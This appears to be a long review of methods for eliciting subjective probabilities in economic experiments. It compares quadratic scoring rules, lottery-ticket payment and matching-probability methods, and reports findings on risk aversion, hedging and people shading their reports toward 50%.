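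Under the 1979 version of prospect theory, a person can prefer a lower chance of winning, because the theory weights winning and losing separately and the weights need not add up to 1. Suppose winning is worth 10 to someone and a consolation prize is worth 9, and that chances of 1%, 50% and 99% get weights of 0.05, 0.42 and 0.90. A 1% chance of winning is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.90 × 9 = 8.6, while a 50% chance is worth 0.42 × 19, about 8.0, so this person would prefer the 1% chance. Hossain and Okui avoid the problem by adding the condition that losing has no positive value, so the loser should get nothing or pay a penalty.

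Lottery payment doesn't prevent insurance across tasks either. If the participant has another stake in the event, the prize may be worth more in one outcome than in the other. Write D₁ for the utility it adds if the event happens and D₀ for the utility it adds if it doesn't. The best report then satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × (D₁/D₀).

Someone who has bet heavily on the event might value an extra $10 half as much if the bet pays off. If they believe the event has a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, their best report is a probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can solve this problem when the utility function isn't fully known. Hossain and Okui consider it a minor worry in laboratories, where participants rarely have a personal stake in a random draw.

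Even when these assumptions hold, the lottery may have little distortion to correct. *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2014) considers people who divide their reports among many intervals of a quantity, such as the percentage of red balls in a cage. Risk aversion should flatten the reported distribution, but at commonly measured levels the predicted effect is almost too small to see. The case for paying in chances is much stronger for a single yes-or-no question.

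### Matching the event to a lottery with known odds

Another method also pays a single fixed prize but doesn't require people to combine the two stages. The participant reports a probability r, and the experimenter draws a number q between 0 and 1. If q is greater than r, the participant gets a lottery that pays the prize with probability q. Otherwise the participant gets a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. Schlag and colleagues trace this matching-probability method to Ducharme and Donnell in 1973, with later variations by Grether, Allen, Holt and, in 2009, Karni.

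Suppose a participant believes 0.75 and reports 0.65. The misreport matters only if q falls between the two numbers, which happens one time in ten. The participant then gets a lottery with an average chance of 70% instead of a bet they think has a 75% chance. This lowers their overall chance of winning, by their own estimate, by half a percentage point. Reporting too high a number can leave the participant with the bet when a better lottery was available.

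In general, reporting r when the belief is p lowers the overall chance of winning by (r − p)²/2, half as much as under the binarized quadratic rule. The table shows this chance under each method for a belief of 0.75.

| Report | Binarized quadratic rule | Matching-probability method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75.00% | 75.00% |
| 0.65 | 80.25% | 77.63% |
| 0.75 | 81.25% | 78.13% |
| 0.85 | 80.25% | 77.63% |

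Healy presents the method as a list of a hundred choices. In each row the participant chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter picks one row at random and pays according to the choice made there. Healy defines the participant's belief as the chance at which they switch from the first bet to the second. A dishonest report gives them the bet they like less in some rows and never gives them a better one. *Explaining the BDM*, a note on this family of mechanisms, states the required assumption, which is that participants never choose a dominated gamble. *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* argues that no method can elicit the same information under weaker assumptions.

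The switching point can still depend on more than how likely the person thinks the event is. Someone whose best guess is 0.75 but who dislikes unknown odds might prefer a known 72% chance to the bet on the event, and so switch earlier. The method would then record a number below 0.75, even though the person chose honestly in every row.

Hossain and Okui prefer their own rule because Karni's version involves two layers of randomness and is hard to extend beyond probabilities. Healy prefers the list because it needs a weaker assumption, even though it penalizes misreporting less. A fair comparison of the two methods requires equal penalties, and Healy's solution is to toss a coin. On heads the binarized rule applies, and on tails the participant's chance of winning is fixed at the experimenter's best guess of the participant's belief. If the belief is 0.75 and the guess is right, an honest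 participant has a 78.13% chance of winning, the same as under the list.

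## Experiments with people paid by the quadratic rule

Under the quadratic rule, risk-averse people should report known probabilities as closer to 0.5 than they are, but rarely as exactly 0.5. Experimenters have repeatedly found reports shifted toward 0.5, and also many more reports of exactly 0.5 than smooth risk aversion can explain.

### Known probabilities and reports of exactly 0.5

In the experiment in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, 93 people reported on events with known probabilities from 0.05 to 1. Exactly 0.5 was given in 15.3% of the reports, compared with the 5% there would have been if everyone had been honest.

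These reports served to correct later ones about uncertain statements. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues gave participants the example that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (*Appendix D. Experimental Instructions of "A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians"*). The correction recovered beliefs from reports other than 0.5.

A later experiment at the University of Amsterdam found an even stronger bias toward 50%. The 45 students paid by the ordinary quadratic rule judged the chance that a random number would fall in each of 20 ranges. One randomly chosen answer earned them between €3 and €15, and a report of 50% guaranteed €12. They reported exactly 50% in 39.8% of all cases, and in 62.2% of those where the true chance was 45% or 55%. On average, their reports were 12 percentage points too close to 50%.

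Smooth risk aversion does not easily explain so many reports of 50%. With square-root utility, the best report for a known chance of 55% is about 54%. Someone risk-averse enough for their best report in that case to be about 50% would also report only about 55% for a known chance of 90%. Rounding to the nearest ten could turn 54% into 50%. Loss aversion could also produce reports of 50% if people regard the €12 as already theirs.

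To test the loss-aversion explanation, the Amsterdam experimenters showed another 46 students a payment table in which any shortfall below €12 was much smaller. The share of exact 50s fell to 10.1%, and the average shading disappeared. The events were the same, so the 50s in the original group can't all have come from poor arithmetic or from using 50% to mean "no idea".

This still doesn't single out loss aversion. Smaller shortfalls make a bolder report more attractive to anyone who dislikes risk, and give anyone who cares only about the average payoff a reason to exaggerate. Individual reports also scattered around the truth about as widely as before, so some people may have been exaggerating while others were still shading. The experimenters then measured the loss aversion of 50 more students, using a single choice among coin flips, and gave each student a table based on the result. The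 average error was 9.4 percentage points with these individual tables and 7.9 when everyone got the same table, a difference that could easily be chance. One choice may be too crude a measure of a person's loss aversion.

### Ten times the money

Most laboratories can't afford payments large enough to worry participants. Armantier and Treich (2010) ran the experiment in *Eliciting Beliefs* in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, partly because the same research budget buys more there. Their 301 participants were current and former university students.

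Each participant saw a table of 149 numbered options. Every option listed one payment if an event happened and another if it didn't, both calculated from the quadratic rule, and the experimenters didn't ask for a probability. Participants chose an option for each of 30 events that involved two ten-sided dice and had probabilities from 3% to 90%. The experimenters then paid them for one event, picked at random.

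The 43 people in the control group could each earn at most 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the exchange rate Armantier and Treich give. A second group of 43 faced payments ten times as large, with a maximum of about $88, slightly more than a university graduate's monthly starting salary. A group of 48 saw the same large amounts but knew they would receive 3,000 francs whatever they chose. In the remaining four groups, participants also had a bonus or a bet that depended on the event whose probability they were reporting.

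The table gives the results for the ten simplest events, such as a number from 1 to 100 falling between 1 and 25. The slope is the rise in the average report for each one-point rise in the true probability, measured at the point where the reports change from too high to too low. Honest reports would have a slope of 1. The last column is calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to the reports.

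| Group | Slope | Probability at which reports cross | Fitted report for a known 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Ten times the payment | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Hypothetical payment, flat fee | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Optional bet, doubled if the event happens | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
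| Optional bet, quadrupled if the event happens | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Multiplying the payments by ten made reports slightly less noisy but much less honest. This is good evidence for risk aversion, because larger payments should not make people more confused about the table or the dice.

The size of the change also helps to distinguish between utility functions. Square-root utility predicts a slope of 0.75 near the middle, almost exactly the control group's, but it predicts the same slope at any stakes. An exponential utility function fitted to the control group predicts that tenfold payments will reduce the slope to about 0.22, much closer to the observed 0.29. Armantier and Treich conclude that relative risk aversion rises with the amount of money, so higher payments can make people's reports worse.

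However, utility can't explain why reports were flatter for the harder events. Ten of these events depended on the sum of the two dice. For another ten, a coin toss decided which of two ranges would count. The probabilities and payments matched those of the simple events, but the control group's slope fell from 0.74 to 0.49 for the sums and 0.56 for the coin tosses. If risk aversion caused all of this flattening, the same people would have a relative risk aversion of about 0.5 for the simple events and 1.5 for the sums.

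Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat odds that are hard to calculate as if they were unknown, and dislike them for that reason. Alternatively, people who are unsure of their arithmetic may start from the middle and not move far enough. The flat-fee group's results support some explanation of this second kind, because its slope also fell, from 0.90 to 0.71 for the sums, even though its members' pay didn't depend on their reports.

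The correction method in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* assumes that a person has one curve linking known probabilities to reports. This is a problem because, as Armantier and Treich point out, the curve depends on how hard the known probabilities are to work out. Even the simple events challenged some of their participants, although easy probabilities seem the natural choice for measuring the curve.

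### Reports used as insurance

A bonus paid if an event happens gives people a reason to report a lower probability, as insurance. Expected utility theory predicts that a risk-averse person will report honestly only when an honest report would give them the same total income whether or not the event happens. With the 2,000-franc bonus, this is the case at a probability of 0.25, whatever the shape of their utility function. With the 8,000-franc bonus it is never the case, so the theory predicts that they will report too low a probability for every uncertain event.

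Participants' reports moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. With the smaller bonus, reports were too high for events with probabilities below 0.43 and too low for those above it. With the larger bonus, the crossover was at 0.39. The bonuses lowered reports mostly for likely events and made no obvious difference for the least likely ones. The shift may have been smaller than predicted because people judge the payment for the report partly on its own and only partly together with the bonus.

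In the two betting groups, each of 41 people, participants received 2,000 francs for each event and could bet any part of it on the event happening. For these groups, the theory predicts that a person who bets some but not all of the money will give the same report however likely they think the event is.

This person can move money between outcomes in two ways. Raising the report r slightly gains (1 − r)/r francs if the event happens for every franc it loses if the event doesn't. A bet that doubles the stake gains one franc for every franc at risk. If the two rates differ, the person can move money to one outcome by the cheaper method, move it back by the other, and come out ahead. The rates are equal at r = 0.5, so the person reports 0.5 and expresses their belief through the size of the bet. If the bet quadruples the stake, it gains three francs for every franc at risk, so the best report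 is 0.25. An even-money side bet can therefore lead someone with smooth risk aversion to report exactly 0.5, which the quadratic rule alone would not.

The actual reports were flatter than the control group's but still rose with the true probability. With the quadrupled bet they crossed at 0.40, not 0.25. People bet more on likely events and lowered their reports for them, as someone buying insurance would. But on average they bet something even on very unlikely events and less than everything on very likely ones, which doesn't fit the theory.

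Armantier and Treich gave participants both decisions side by side for each event, which made the link between them easy to see. In most experiments on games, people have to notice such a link themselves. Blanco and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing participants paid for both tasks with participants paid for one task chosen at random. Many participants distorted both their stated beliefs and their actions when the opportunity to hedge was transparent and the incentive strong, but Blanco and colleagues found no major problem when the opportunity was less prominent.

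Outside the laboratory, people may have far more at stake in an event than in their forecast of it. Armantier and Treich give as examples the stock market, a natural disaster and the future of a person's industry. The researcher usually can't observe these stakes and so can't correct for them.

### Working back from reports to beliefs

When people have no outside stake in the event, a researcher can try to estimate how risk averse they are and undo the effect on their reports. Andersen, Fountain, Harrison and Rutström (2014) do this in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* by finding the combination of risk attitudes and beliefs that makes people's observed choices most likely. They use choices between gambles with known odds to estimate how curved the utility function is, and then infer which belief would lead someone with that utility function to report as they did. Because they estimate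 both together, uncertainty about a person's risk attitude carries over into the estimate of their belief.

That uncertainty can substantially change the belief a researcher infers from a report. Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a person who has power utility with a parameter of 0.57 believes 0.70 and reports 0.66. The same report would imply a belief of 0.66 if the person had no risk aversion, and about 0.75 if they had logarithmic utility. The method therefore depends on people being about as cautious when they report as when they choose between gambles, and on the researcher having the right model of choice. Andersen and co-authors paid up to $100 for a report and, according to Armantier and Treich, found that relative risk aversion probably rises with the stakes.

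With small payments, reports may need hardly any correction. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, showed 21 people sequences of twenty coin tosses. Each sequence came either from a fair coin or from one that repeated its previous result 70% of the time, and participants reported the probability that it came from the second coin. A perfect report earned about 56 US cents.

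The same people then chose among gambles with known odds and the same pairs of payments as the quadratic rule, but without the probability reports attached. Sonnemans and Offerman used these choices to correct each person's reports. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* later made a similar correction using reports on known probabilities.

For the 18 people whose choices were consistent enough to use, this correction changed a report by 3.6 percentage points on average. The mean report was 60.8% before correction and 60.3% after it, while the evidence in the tosses supported only 45.9%. Participants were far too quick to take streaks as a sign of the unusual coin, and this error was much larger than any distortion from the payment rule. The result is reassuring, but the sample was small, little money was at stake, and the instructions had told participants that reporting their true beliefs was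 in their interest.

The correction matters more when researchers draw conclusions from how extreme the reports are. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) paid people by the quadratic rule to predict their opponents' next actions in a repeated game with two actions for each player. The stated beliefs were extreme and varied widely from round to round, but players still chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time. Palfrey and Wang (2009) paid new participants to predict play in the same games, using the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule or the rule without squares. Reports were most spread out under the rule without squares, and reports under the two proper rules seemed to match actual frequencies better.

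Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suggest another reading of both results. If the participants were risk averse, their true beliefs were even more extreme than their reports. They may have overreacted badly to the latest moves, and shading may have hidden some of the overreaction, which would make reports under the proper rules more accurate than the beliefs behind them. The rule without squares rewards honest reporting by someone with logarithmic utility, so the widely spread reports under that rule could be the participants' true beliefs.

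This rereading is possible but untested, and Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller say their concern is purely theoretical. One of Palfrey and Wang's findings is evidence against the strongest version, in which people have logarithmic utility. The linear rule often drew reports of 0 or 1, which people with logarithmic utility would give only if they were certain. People who care mainly about the average payment would give such reports whenever they thought one outcome more likely than the other. Milder shading under the quadratic rule remains plausible.

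Nyarko and Schotter's players, unlike outside observers, also had a stake in what they were predicting, because their opponent's move affected their earnings. Armantier and Treich suggest that this stake could help explain why players and observers of the same game make different predictions, and why some players don't act on the beliefs they state.

### Paying a flat fee, or nothing for accuracy

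In Armantier and Treich's experiment, the group paid a flat fee regardless of accuracy gave the least biased reports of the seven groups, but also the noisiest. For the ten simple events, its members put neighbouring probabilities in the wrong order 1.7 times on average, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. They might, for instance, choose a higher option for a 5% event than for a 15% one. Armantier and Treich note that Gächter and Renner also found less noise when people had money at stake.

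Sonnemans and Offerman found no such trade-off. In a second experiment, participants estimated how much of each of 20 wheels of fortune was blue. They could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel before answering, at about three seconds a spin, so the number of spins they asked for measured their effort. The 33 people on a flat fee asked for about as many spins as the 23 people paid by the quadratic rule, and their estimates were about as accurate. The flat-fee group's estimates were more accurate for three of the wheels with more extreme proportions.

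The quadratic rule also had drawbacks. Sonnemans and Offerman dropped four people who had misunderstood the task, all from the quadratic group, whose instructions were longer and more complicated. Of those who remained in that group, one reported 50% for 16 of the 20 wheels, and two others reported 50% for all of the last eight or ten. With groups this small, though, a modest benefit from payment could easily go undetected, and people may enjoy watching a wheel spin enough to try hard anyway.

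Whether a flat fee or payment for accuracy is better depends on what the researcher wants to know. A flat fee suits an estimate of a group's average belief, because averaging over many people removes most of the noise but none of the shared bias. Careless answers are a bigger problem for a researcher who needs each person's own belief. Sonnemans and Offerman still prefer to pay for accuracy, because people who also have a paid decision to make might neglect a question that earns them nothing.

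## Experiments with people paid in chances of a prize

In theory, lottery payment gives people the same reason to report honestly whatever their attitude to risk. Experimenters mostly find that it produces more accurate reports than the quadratic rule paid in money. It compares much less favorably with simply assuring people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. People who see exactly how their reports affect their chances often move those reports away from the truth.

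### Lottery payment against money

Hossain and Okui tried both rules on 153 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. The students knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue and black, and reported the chance of drawing a particular colour. After ten practice rounds, each student gave one paid report under each rule. Lottery payment either added 600 yen to a student's starting money or took 200 yen away, and the quadratic rule changed it by an amount within that range.

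In the 2010 version of their paper, the root-mean-square error was about 10 percentage points under lottery payment and 13 under the quadratic rule. In lines fitted to the reports, the average report for a known 10% chance was 12% under lottery payment and 17% under the quadratic rule. For a known 90% chance, it was 85% and 84%, so most of the improvement was at low probabilities. More risk-averse students gave flatter reports under the quadratic rule but not under lottery payment, as the theory predicts.

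Each student had read the instructions for both rules, which may have revealed the purpose of the experiment. Hossain and Okui also excluded about a tenth of the reports from their analysis. According to Erkal and colleagues, the pair dropped the least accurate 5%, along with any report more than 20 points from the truth unless the error was toward 50%. Hossain and Okui found no sign that either rule produced more of the excluded reports, and other exclusion criteria gave similar results.

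Erkal and colleagues repeated the test with 120 people in Melbourne. They kept every report and compared people who had so far seen only one of the rules. For known chances of 10%, 25%, 75% and 90%, the average error was 10 points under lottery payment and 13 under the quadratic rule. Among people whose choices between gambles showed risk aversion, the averages were 9 and 15 points. For everyone else, the average error was about the same under both rules.

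This is good evidence that lottery payment reduces a distortion caused by risk aversion, but it did not remove all of the shading. Honest reports of those four chances would have been 32.5 points from 50% on average. The risk-averse people's reports were 19 points away under the quadratic rule and 25 under lottery payment, so lottery payment closed less than half of the gap. Random error near the ends of the scale may account for some of the rest.

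Harrison and colleagues spun a cage of red and white balls for ten turns in front of students, covered it, and asked for the chance of drawing a red ball. Each of the 138 students gave one report and could earn up to $50. Reports from students paid in chances of a prize were on average 18.7 percentage points from 50% and 12.8 points from the true share of red balls. Reports from students paid in money were closer to 50%, at 14.2 points, and further from the true share, at 15.2 points.

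Harrison and colleagues could not observe what the students believed, so they estimated the money group's beliefs by correcting for the risk aversion of similar students in other experiments. In the session with 17 red balls, the money group's average report was 34%, and the correction lowered it to 30%. The lottery group's average was 27%, excluding one student who reported 100%. The remaining difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 17 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

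In theory, lottery payment should make little difference in tasks where risk aversion barely affects the answers. Harrison and colleagues gave another 126 students one such task, which was to spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the share of red balls. The average answers under the two kinds of payment differed by two percentage points, well within what chance would produce.

Experimenters also use lottery tickets to make people act as if they were risk neutral in tasks that don't involve reporting beliefs, but the evidence that this works is more mixed there. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in tickets and another in money for choosing between gambles and putting values on them. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the difference grew when participants could easily look up the gambles' expected values.

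Harrison and two co-authors ran a simpler test in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2013) and found that paying people in lottery tickets did shift their choices toward risk neutrality. But in *The binary lottery procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (2021), which used two standard tests of risk attitudes, fewer than half of the participants paid this way behaved as if they were risk neutral.

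### What people know about the incentives

Paying people in chances of a prize can work better than the quadratic rule and still not make them report truthfully. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that experimenters should check whether people actually report truthfully under a mechanism, even if theory predicts that they will. A mechanism under which they do is behaviorally incentive compatible, and Danz and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for this. First, telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful. Second, when people choose directly among the payments, without being asked for a belief, most should pick the one that is best in theory.

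They tested the binarized scoring rule against both requirements. For the first, they recruited 299 students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red urn or a blue urn. Participants knew the chance that it would choose the red one, for example 8 in 10, and their first task was to report that chance. They only had to repeat a number they had just read. They could win $8, and the instructions told all of them that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The five groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned:

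- The Information group read how the computer would decide who won. As they moved a slider to choose a report, the screen showed the chance of winning if the urn was red and the chance if it was blue.
- The Calculator group had all this and a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance.
- The Description group read how the computer would decide, but saw no figures.
- The No Information group had only the assurance that accuracy was best.
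- The Feedback group started with the same assurance, and after each round saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned.

Danz and colleagues call a report false if it differs from the stated chance. The table gives false reports as a percentage of all reports. The last two columns cover only stated chances other than 50%, and leave out the few reports on the opposite side of 50% from the stated chance.

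| Group | All chances | Stated chance of 50% | Other chances | Too near 50% | Too near 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| No Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

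Seeing the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the increase was in reports too close to 50%. False reports in the Information group were off by 17 points on average. Only 15% of that group reported the stated chance in every round, compared with 50% of the No Information group.

In the Feedback group, false reports became more common as the rounds went on, mainly for chances other than 50%. Danz and colleagues take the group's results as further evidence that learning about the incentives pulls reports toward the centre. But by the last two rounds, far more of the false reports were too extreme than too near 50%. One possible reason is that these participants saw only the chance of the prize they had earned for the urn the computer had chosen. When that was the likelier urn, a more extreme report would have earned them a higher chance.

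A working-paper version from 2020, *Belief Elicitation*, gives an error rate above 40% under full information. The published article gives 41.5% for all stated chances and 52.8% for those other than 50%. Both versions report that 15% of participants were always truthful. The working paper's abstract attributes the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives, while the published article divides them among several causes.

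Danz and colleagues also ran the comparison online for the quadratic rule. The rate of false reports was 39.2% when participants had information about the incentives and 25.6% when they did not. The 39.2% is not strictly comparable with the lottery version's 41.5%, which came from a laboratory, but there is no sign of a large advantage for lottery payment. This need not contradict Erkal and colleagues, who measured the size of errors, not their frequency. Erkal and colleagues also gave participants a payoff calculator under both rules, so their experiment could not show how either rule compares with a bare assurance.

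Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-analysed the data for the Institute for Replication. They confirmed the bias toward the centre, including in robustness checks. Their result makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but because they used the same data, it does not show that other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment with the same two information conditions, using the odds of the UK National Lottery. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

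### Choosing among the lotteries directly

To test their second requirement, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people a list of eleven pairs of lottery tickets. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and the eleven pairs were those the binarized scoring rule offers for reports of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Participants knew the chance that the red ticket would count, and chose one pair.

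With a 20% chance that red counts, the best pair gives a 36% chance of winning on the red ticket and 96% on the blue one, or 84% overall. About half of the participants (50.6%) chose a pair with more equal chances and 19.8% chose a more lopsided one, so at most 30% chose the best pair. When the chance of red was 30%, 38.3% chose a more equal pair and at most 43% chose the best one.

Participants in this test got no advice about which choice was right, so it measures how attractive the incentives are by themselves. The incentives were not attractive enough to make participants choose as accurately as people reporting the same chances in the main experiment. This suggests that much of the accuracy in the main experiment came from the assurance in the instructions.

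### A gap in confidence that depends on the instructions

Biased reports can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about more than the beliefs themselves. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. Participants added up numbers and chose whether to earn a fixed amount for each correct answer or compete in a tournament. In the original, men were more confident of their rank than women, which explained part of the difference in entry.

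The new version used lottery payment to elicit beliefs from 142 students in California about their rank in a group of four. Some students saw the chances of winning for each possible report, and the others had only the assurance. Without the figures, women's estimates of the chance that they had come first were 15 percentage points lower than those of men with the same performance. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Men's stated beliefs were further from the centre without the figures, so a pull toward the centre changed them more.

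The effect also appeared in the analysis of who chose to enter the tournament. In the group without figures, women were 26 percentage points less likely to enter than equally able men, and 15 points less likely after adjusting for confidence. In the group with figures, the gap was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after it. A researcher with data only from the group with figures would conclude that confidence does not help explain why fewer women compete.

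The comparison is not decisive, because chance alone could have produced the 11-point difference between the two confidence gaps. The standard errors that Danz and colleagues give for each gap imply a standard error of about 8 points for the difference. Recalde and Vesterlund provide better support. They repeated the original study with 263 people, but asked only for each person's most likely rank and paid for a correct guess. They found a clear gap in confidence that explained part of the gap in entry, as in the group without figures.

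### Why people shade when risk aversion gives them no reason to

Under the theory's assumptions, if participants still shade their reports when they are paid in lottery chances, risk aversion can't be the cause. Each participant ends up with either $8 or nothing, so it makes no difference how they would value the amounts in between.

Danz and colleagues measured participants' risk attitudes and found no relation to false reports or to the pull toward 50%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also found no relation under the quadratic rule, where theory predicts one. Their measure of risk attitudes may have been too noisy.

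One participant did describe themselves as averse to risk, and said they had mostly stayed at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn came up. This participant was hedging by narrowing the gap between two chances of winning, rather than between two amounts of money. The theory rules that out by assuming that people combine the two chances into one.

Small penalties can't explain why people in the Information group leaned toward 50%, because a report 10 points too high lowers the chance of winning the prize by as much as one 10 points too low. The No Information group faced the same penalties without knowing it and was much more truthful. At most, small penalties let some other motive determine what people report, since misreporting lowers their chance of winning only slightly.

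Misreading the payoffs could lead people to shade their reports toward 50%. For a report of 80%, the screen showed a 96% chance of winning with one urn and 36% with the other. For a report of 50%, it showed 75% with either urn. Someone who takes a simple average of the two chances, ignoring how likely each urn is, gets 66% for the honest report of 80% and 75% for the report of 50%. In a survey after the experiment, one participant wrote that leaving both chances at 75% had seemed the best way to make money. People who give the unlikely urn only somewhat too much weight would report something between 50% and 80%.

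The Calculator group offers a test, since the tool did the weighting for them. Reports too near 50% fell from 28.3% to 16.9%, and there were no longer more of them than of reports that were too extreme. Danz and colleagues use this to divide up the false reports about chances other than 50%:

- The No Information group's rate was 38% of the Information group's, so they attribute that share to the task itself, for example to confusion about the question.
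- The calculator removed another 25%, which they attribute to failure to combine the two chances.
- The remaining 37% must come from something else about the incentives, such as a taste for hedging.

These shares are rough because they assume that the calculator eliminated all failures to combine the chances and had no other effect. But the calculator may have worked partly as advice, since participants had to enter their true belief and it then showed that reporting the same number was best. It also seems to have helped mainly people who did well on a test of reflective thinking, so others may still have been unable to combine the chances.

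A preference for hedging is also hard to distinguish from a habit of choosing the middle option when unsure. In the direct choice among lottery pairs, the pair with two 75% chances was sixth in a list of eleven, so people could have chosen it because they wanted equal chances or because they had no idea what to do.

### Conservatism and cognitive noise

Psychologists documented overly moderate beliefs long before economists considered paying people in lottery chances. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue and the other with the colours reversed. Someone picks a bag at random, and twelve draws from it give eight red chips and four blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that it is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin,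 2019), a review, finds that people usually infer too little from such draws and that the shortfall grows with the number of draws, though they can infer too much when each draw provides little information.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, propose that a person who is unsure how to work out the right answer arrives at a noisy estimate and compromises between it and a default, often 50% when there are two possibilities. Enke and Graeber asked participants how certain they were that their answer was close to the best one. Less certain people gave answers more compressed toward the middle, both when updating beliefs and when valuing gambles.

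Noise about the payoffs is a more likely cause of the false reports in the table than noise about the probability itself. Once the screen shows two chances of winning that change with every movement of the slider, people may no longer be sure that repeating the number is the best response, and 50% is an obvious fallback. The improvement with the calculator fits this account and a failure to combine chances equally well. Noise about the probability is unlikely because repeating "8 in 10" is easy and the No Information group did not shift its reports toward 50%. Conservatism can't explain the false reports, because participants had no evidence to learn from.

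Both conservatism and noise should matter more when people have to work out a probability. In the main experiment, participants next saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time, and updated their report after each. When the draws left it uncertain which urn had been chosen, participants gave the mathematically correct answer only 6.9% of the time, so Danz and colleagues counted reports more than 15 points away from it. These made up 33% of the reports in the Information group and between 25% and 28% in most of the other groups.

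The errors people made when they knew little about the incentives could include conservatism, bad arithmetic and any other mistake in updating. Knowing more about the incentives added another error. When the correct answer was neither certain nor close to 50%, 11.6% of reports in the Information group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the No Information group. Both groups saw the same kinds of evidence, so slow learning can't explain the difference.

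### Unpaid reports and matching probabilities

If information about the incentives does harm, an experimenter might do as well without incentives. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared a flat fee, lottery payment and the matching-probability method, in which the participant's report decides whether they get a bet on the event or a lottery with known odds. It found no difference in average accuracy for induced probabilities. For other beliefs, people paid the flat fee gave the most reports of exactly 50%, which may mean some of them weren't trying.

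However, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that people made larger errors under lottery payment than when they stated their belief and earned nothing for accuracy. The matching-probability method also lowered accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort.

People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors than others under the matching-probability method, but not under lottery payment. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, people who found the matching-probability method difficult often worked harder at it and became more accurate, which did not happen with lottery payment. Better explanations might therefore fix the matching-probability method,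 but the errors under lottery payment seem to come from more than a lack of numerical skill.

All of these participants were online, and the probabilities were induced. An unpaid person can copy or calculate an induced probability about as well as a paid one, so the experiment is a hard test for any payment scheme. It is weaker evidence about beliefs that take effort to form, because paying for accuracy might make people think harder about them.

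### What experimenters can do

Danz and colleagues reviewed papers that used lottery payment and found that about 70% gave participants some figures for the incentives, which is the least reliable way to use the method. Their results favour paying by the rule, telling participants truthfully that accuracy gives them the best chance of winning, and leaving out the figures. A short description of the procedure does little harm, as the Description group shows, and lets participants work out the incentives if they want to.

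Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this advice, because incentives are supposed to encourage people to tell the truth, and here they work best when people can't see them. The payment rule itself can hardly have influenced anyone in the No Information group. Participants were following an instruction they trusted, and a group with reason to distrust the experimenter might not follow it. In a later review, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs are not behaviorally incentive compatible.

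An experimenter can easily check for the problem by including a few questions with known probabilities, or by showing the figures to a random half of the participants. If the two groups report differently, people in at least one group are not reporting what they believe.

Danz and colleagues also suggest asking simpler questions when a study doesn't need an exact probability, as many don't. If a theory predicts that people will act once they think an event has more than a 30% chance, the experimenter can ask only whether their belief is above 30%, by letting them choose between a prize if the event happens and a 30% chance of the same prize. To learn which of two outcomes a person thinks is more likely, the experimenter can ask them to name one and pay a fixed amount if it happens, so they can't give an answer in the middle.

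## Risk attitudes of language models in choices between gambles

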